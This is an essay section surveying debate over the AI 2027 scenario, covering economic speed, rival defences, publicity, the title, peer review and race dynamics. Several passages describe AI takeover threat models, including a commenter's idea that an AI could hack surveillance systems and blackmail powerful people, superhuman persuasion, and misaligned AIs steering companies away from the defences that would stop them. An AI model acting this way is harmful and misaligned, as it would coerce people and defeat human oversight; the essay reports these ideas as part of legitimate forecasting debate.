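Alexander has become less sure of the argument he explained in 2025. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he called self-improvement one of the "biggest blank spots" in his model. He wrote that nobody knows how research behaves when there is far more talent than compute, and that it could either fizzle out or "go vertical". He preferred Lifland's later dates partly because Kokotajlo's dates depend on a long argument, which he couldn't entirely follow, about why limited compute won't slow algorithmic progress. He also thought that algorithms might depend on compute more than he had expected. If so, the even split in his calculation overstates the contribution of algorithms.

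### Rebuilding the economy

AI 2027 bases its case for a fast economic transformation on a comparison with American bomber production in the Second World War. The government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run, and three years later the plant was producing a bomber an hour. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander attributed this speed to nearly unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's experience of building and staffing factories.

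He then argued that superintelligence would have the same advantages. Investors would be eager to fund it, and governments would support it for fear of falling behind China, since they might be choosing between 25% and 50% annual growth. It could also buy the factories it needed, because OpenAI was already worth more than all American car companies except Tesla combined. New factories could be built in special economic zones, free of the usual regulations. All this makes a three-year conversion believable, but Alexander still doubted that it could happen in one year, as it does in the scenario.

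Readers on Astral Codex Ten asked what the factories would make. One person replied that the scenario's figure was a million robots a month by 2029. They disagreed with that number but thought it achievable if someone bought a fifth of the world's car factories and converted them within six months. But Willow Run, Ford's bomber plant in the Second World War, made a product that engineers already understood. One reader wrote that current robots were "janky and pretty useless" and might never get enough energy from batteries. Another wondered who would install all the new equipment while every other industry was competing for the same skilled workers, and how long the supply chains would take to adapt.

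One answer was that factory robots wouldn't need to be clever if an AI elsewhere controlled them, so engineers would only have to design good sensors and hands. One commenter said robot arms are rare because few products are cheaper to make with them, and that this would change if the arms became a military priority. If these points are right, the engineering would be easier, but the installation and supply problems would remain. Because of those problems and the slow experiments that new materials and medicines require, the one-year estimate looks like the weakest part of the forecast.

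Superhuman persuasion would shorten some of these delays, because an AI could talk officials and owners into cooperating. The team weakly predicted that such persuasion was possible. Alexander argued that the most charming person alive is just the extreme of a bell curve, and that it would be a strange coincidence if nothing could be more charming, just as Usain Bolt is nowhere near the speed of light. One commenter replied that people have spent 300,000 years evolving to distrust shamans and leaders, and thought an AI would do better to hack surveillance systems and blackmail the 10,000 most powerful people in America.

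Alexander's argument makes it likely that AI could be somewhat more persuasive than any person, but unlike a runner, a persuader faces an audience that can learn to resist. He thought the scenario would change little without superhuman persuasion. That seems right for research inside data centres, but the economic forecast depends more on persuasion, because one of his reasons for expecting government support was that superintelligence would be good at politics.

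The forecasts in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* are much slower than the scenario's. They count from AGI, which the post defines as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

| Time after AGI until… | 25% likely within | 50% likely within | 75% likely within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | – |
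| AI with its own labs and factories could make a century's technological progress in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

He based the ten years for jobs on how long personal computers took to spread through most workplaces, about 20 years, and on signs that AI is spreading faster. Regulation was his main reason for expecting a longer wait. He also suspected that technology advances partly through tinkering, so that many people have to work with one generation of tools before anyone can invent the next.

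### Would rivals and defences keep up?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepted the scenario's fast progress for the sake of argument but disputed what it says would follow. He thought the scenario assumed that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay about the same. Yet the scenario also has medicine curing cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest can put air filters and virus detectors in people's buildings.

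He worked this out for the biological weapons that end the "race" version. Cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immune systems by 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thought was enough to stop even measles. He also expected AI to help programmers find the bugs in critical software before attackers could, and personal AIs to help their owners resist manipulation. The defences wouldn't have to be perfect, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose. He conceded that all this works only if security is controlled locally and the attacker can't hack the defences or persuade people not to build them.

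Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a friendly superintelligence could block any particular attack, but said there might not be one. In the "race" ending, nobody learns how to make AI loyal, and the misaligned AIs control the companies that would build the defences. They could fund impressive safety projects while neglecting the few that would stop them. Even friendly AIs would probably lose if they were six months behind. He admitted that a real conflict would probably be messier than the scenario's, which the team had kept simple partly to save words.

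Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, disagreed about the six months. He wrote that if a takeover needs physical infrastructure that takes years to build, the defenders have time to catch up. So the doubts about robots and factories also matter for the scenario's ending. The slower the economy changes, the less a short software lead helps, unless the leading AI uses it to take control of its rivals, as Kokotajlo feared.

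Max Harms, who wrote MIRI's response to the scenario, also disagreed mainly about how big a lead to expect. He expected progress to be only slightly slower than in the scenario, because bottlenecks would appear sooner and be harder to ease. But he called it "very wrong" to have one company more than three months ahead, since ideas spread as researchers change jobs, publish their work and talk at parties. Kokotajlo replied that he now saw the race as closer than he had before, but still thought it reasonable to expect one company to regain a lead of a couple of months.

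The team's own grading found that the race has stayed close so far. Kokotajlo had told Buterin that he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during the intelligence explosion. Even then, at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expected the extra work of aligning it to delay that company by more than three months.

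## How far did the scenario spread, and was its publicity fair?

AI 2027 reached far more people than a technical forecast usually does, apparently including the US vice president. Any effect on decisions is much harder to show. Its success also drew complaints about how the team had presented it, because most of its audience would never look at the models behind it.

### Who read it

Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's survey of the response, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Kokotajlo also went on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and talked to the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Team members gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had received the full draft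 before publication, reviewed the scenario on his blog. titotal had meant to ignore the scenario and wait for its predictions to fail, but changed plans by June because one YouTube video about it had millions of views. Researchers who searched Chinese-language platforms analysed nine responses, from mainstream news to personal blogs.

On 21 May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". He didn't name the paper, but Kokotajlo had recently been a guest on Douthat's podcast, and readers took Vance to mean AI 2027. The remark was a small part of the interview, and the summary in RealClearReligion's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025) mentions deportations, tariffs and Vance's faith, but not AI.

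Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." On LessWrong, one critic took this as proof that the scenario had failed to make a pause seem like a serious option. Another commenter called Vance's answer a big accomplishment, since he hadn't dismissed a pause outright even though Washington had been preoccupied with competition with China for over a decade. The reply was that when policymakers must choose between pausing and beating China, the pause loses "100 times out of 100".

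Vance's answer shows that he had thought about the problem, but he might have given the same answer without reading the scenario.

By July 2026, Alexander had written in *Introducing Plan A* that the team had "gained worldwide fame", and Axios was quoting Larsen on the new plan. But Alexander began the same post by saying nobody had a plan for what to do if powerful AI turned out to be real. The team had never expected the wider public to be very alarmed. It predicted that only 4% of people would name AI in Gallup's 2027 poll on the most important problem, partly because the poll's results are hard to shift; climate change had just scored 1%.

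### The year in the title

By launch, every author's median forecast was later than 2027. Kokotajlo later wrote on LessWrong that delaying the story's events by a year wouldn't have changed its implications. He had mentioned the difference in a footnote, on social media and to the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose, and "didn't expect people to make such a big deal of this".

The team had surveyed its members about the scenario's name. Kokotajlo's favourite was "What 2027 Looks Like", named after his 2021 essay, followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". In hindsight, he thought only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better than "AI 2027".

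A scenario can reasonably run faster than its authors expect. The reader Yitzi wrote an alternative in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The team replied in its survey that each shock might have a 30% chance, so a story about the most likely course of events would leave all of them out, even though at least one would probably happen. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. That is more than twice the chance of any other single combination, but there is still a 66% chance of at least one delay. This justifies setting the story in 2027, but not putting the year in the title, where people would read it as the forecast.

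In 2025 Taylor Lunt, who uses language models for programming, posted a set of predictions for the end of 2027 on LessWrong and called the scenario "way off". Kokotajlo replied that the team also expected timelines longer than 2027. Lunt pointed out that the website had no banner saying so and that its address still contained the year. Kokotajlo said the team had already moved the footnote to the title because of such criticism, and conceded that they could have put it in the main text. Lunt thought the footnote was still easy to miss, but added, "I don't think you guys actually misrepresented anything."

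That verdict seems fair. The authors had disclosed their later dates, but not where a casual visitor would notice them, and they added a clearer note only in November 2025, after the first wave of publicity. Kokotajlo and Lunt also disagreed about timing. Kokotajlo thought a superhuman coder would probably arrive within about five years, while Lunt guessed 2050 and called the guess almost worthless. Lunt expected language models to plateau, which looks much less likely now that AI completes nearly half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided.

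The team was willing to bet on its forecasts, though it didn't expect to win every time. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, bet that by April 2028 the scenario would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. He stands to win $100 or lose $800. The bet favours the team if its chance of winning is above one in nine, yet the survey's writer joked that the team was "basically giving money away to Jan".

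Another reader complained that life in the story stays too normal, as if the team had put respectability ahead of accuracy. Kokotajlo partly agreed. He expected superintelligence to bring many shocks that the team couldn't include because nobody had imagined them, but he thought the team might have warned readers of this more clearly.

### Did the research make it look too certain?

Lunt also objected that the 193 pages of supporting research made guesses look like findings. In the takeoff supplement, for example, the forecasters estimated that people working without AI would need 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best human researchers to one that far surpasses them. They cut this to a few months by assuming that AI would make research 25 times faster. Lunt accepted the arithmetic but found no evidence for choosing 19 years over one month or a thousand years.

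Many readers assumed that the story came from the models. One person who worked on AI 2027 said the timelines model was closer to a rough check that the scenario's premise wasn't crazy. A commenter replied that most of the people they knew outside AI research were "extremely surprised" to hear this. Kokotajlo said the team wrote the story and the supplements in parallel. The compute forecast went directly into the story, he said, while he used the timelines model mostly to check a date he had already chosen, though he would have changed the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

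The mistakes titotal found do more damage to the publicity than to the story. The model did not generate the story, but the research was a large part of why people took it more seriously than other fiction about AI. Some readers found the scenario distressing, and titotal had seen people base life decisions on it.

### Is open criticism a kind of peer review?

When titotal's critique came out, the economist Tyler Cowen presented it as support for his long-held view that warnings about AI doom need formal modelling and traditional peer review. Mowshowitz thought this absurd. He saw the exchange as peer review working in public ("This is the peer! This is the review!"), since an expert had examined the model in detail and the forecasters had replied and fixed their mistakes.

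Several of his readers disagreed. They argued that journals review a paper before publication, whereas most people who would ever read AI 2027 had already seen the uncorrected version. One contrasted titotal, a "random blogger", with a team that had been in the *New York Times*. Another argued that an independent editor would have sent the work to anonymous reviewers and could have insisted on changes. Mowshowitz's supporters replied that journals are too slow for a subject that changes every few months, and that peer review often misses even fraud.

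The team had asked for a lot of feedback in advance, but one member acknowledged that almost none of the people who read late drafts of the scenario looked at the timelines write-up. The team had asked a few forecasters to review it, mainly to estimate its inputs, and nobody raised the problems that titotal later did. The timelines model had received perhaps 5% as much effort as the scenario.

This supports Cowen's critics on journals but not on the timing of review. The team could have had someone check the code before launch without going through a journal. Public criticism tends to come late. For example, titotal looked closely only after the scenario had spread.

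Mowshowitz also objected to titotal's title, which called the timeline models "bad". He thought the word was meant to lower AI 2027's status among people who read only the title. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, defended it as an efficient way to tell a community that it was giving the models too much respect. Another commenter accused Mowshowitz of a double standard. The commenter said AI 2027 had used gripping fiction and a media campaign to raise the status of short timelines, and that both would work just as well for a false forecast. Someone who had worked on AI 2027 replied that the team had tried hard to make it persuasive only if its claims were true.

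Commenters then argued over whether Astral Codex Ten avoids such titles. One thought it usually did, while another cited Alexander's own "Moldbug Sold Out". The charge of a double standard is reasonable, since one blunt word in the title of a long technical argument is much less persuasive than a professionally written story about the end of the world.

### Does it read like a pitch for OpenAI?

The blogger SE Gyges went further in *AGI Probably Not 2027* (2025), arguing that the scenario amounts to OpenAI's pitch to investors. OpenAI had lost about $5 billion in 2024, expected to lose $8 billion in 2025 and was trying to raise $40 billion, which would last five years at the 2025 rate. Gyges argued that to survive, the company needed a breakthrough that would put its products far ahead of its rivals'. In AI 2027, OpenBrain gets such a breakthrough just in time and earns $191 billion a year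 by October 2027. Its American competitors hardly matter, and the threat from China gives the government a reason to help it.

Gyges claimed that Kokotajlo had absorbed OpenAI's view of the world while working there, so that wherever the future was unclear, the scenario matched what OpenAI would prefer. Gyges didn't accuse anyone of taking money or lying.

A commenter who had known Kokotajlo before he joined OpenAI called this "completely ridiculous". Kokotajlo already held similar views before joining, and most of his co-authors had never worked at a leading AI company. When he left, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he risked losing equity worth millions of dollars. Gyges accepted that Kokotajlo was sincere but thought that people who quit a company in protest often keep most of its assumptions.

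A forecast can resemble an investor pitch, but the resemblance is weak evidence against it. Someone raising money for AI and someone warning about it both have to believe that AI will soon be very powerful, so their stories will overlap even if neither influenced the other. Unlike most investor pitches, the scenario includes an ending in which AI kills almost everyone. Gyges also misread a key number, OpenBrain's 50% research speedup, as a lead over its competitors, and later admitted the mistake. The number compares OpenBrain's progress with and without AI. Gyges's criticism of OpenBrain's commanding lead is more convincing, because the real race has stayed much closer.

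In the discussion of *AGI Probably Not 2027*, a reader who liked the critique's second half found the scenario "weirdly flattering" to Trump and Vance. Kokotajlo replied that he and his co-authors had meant to show a bumbling government swayed by corporate lobbyists, and apologised that this hadn't come through. He disagreed with most of Gyges's points but praised the careful reading, and wished more critics would write rival scenarios, which would be easier to compare with his.

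### Could it encourage the race it warns about?

Gyges also feared that stories about an arms race with China help to start one, and said people should stop telling them. AI 2027 had already addressed part of this concern in a footnote, which says that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and continues, "We emphatically are not doing this". Its writers hoped the events they described would not happen.

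The footnote addresses motives but not the worry about the scenario's effects. In the scenario, racing leads to extinction and slowing down leads to survival, so anyone who finishes it should see a reason not to race. But someone who remembers only that China steals the model and stays two months behind could easily conclude that America must go faster. Vance's answer to Douthat fits that reading, though American officials were worried about losing to China long before AI 2027.

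The team's 2026 plan addresses the question Vance raised. As Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find existing ones and move them to datacentres that each side can inspect. The team estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If those estimates are roughly right, neither country would have to trust the other to slow down.

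### What is a wrong forecast worth?

Lunt worried that if 2028 arrived without a catastrophe, people would dismiss AI safety as they had the supposed apocalypse of 2012. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) looks back at a well-known forecast that had erred in the other direction, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report. The report estimated when AI would match people by comparing the compute needed to train it with various biological quantities. Cotra's central date was in the 2050s, which Alexander no longer found plausible. But he credited her with foreseeing the AI boom and the gains from larger training runs, and thought most of the people who had challenged her assumptions had turned out to be wrong.

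Cotra's main error was to estimate algorithmic progress much too low. One commenter suspected that social pressure had pushed her towards a respectable date, whether or not she noticed. Alexander replied that she had used the only study of algorithmic progress then available, which left her little room to adjust the figure. The commenter pointed out that she had later made about five other changes that brought her date forward, so she had had other choices, but admitted that the suspicion was hard to disprove. AI 2027 is equally open to it, because its writers spent time with people who expected AI soon.

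Another reader complained that people had treated Cotra's median as a "countdown timer" despite her warnings about uncertainty. AI 2027 had the same problem, and its title made the problem worse. But a commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, who had faced similar difficulties with their own report, thought the AI 2027 team had been about as open as possible about the limits of its approach, and gracious to the many people who misread it.

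In defence of Cotra, one reader said that correcting the faulty number in her model was more convincing than relying on impressions from using the latest AI. This is a good argument for publishing a model even if it might be wrong, because critics can find the mistake and work out how much it matters, as titotal did with AI 2027. Alexander also gave some of this criticism a larger audience in *Open Thread 422*, where he highlighted a comment by David Schneider-Joseph that made a point about Cotra's estimates Alexander hadn't heard before.

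The commenter who suspected social pressure thought forecasters spent too much effort on dates. Before the industrial revolution, they argued, predicting which industries would change first would have been more useful than guessing its starting year. On that view, the most useful parts of AI 2027 are its descriptions of how events might unfold, such as coding agents taking off before other kinds and companies keeping their best models for their own research. But a description without dates doesn't help much with choices like the one in Lifland's law school example, which depend on roughly how much time is left.
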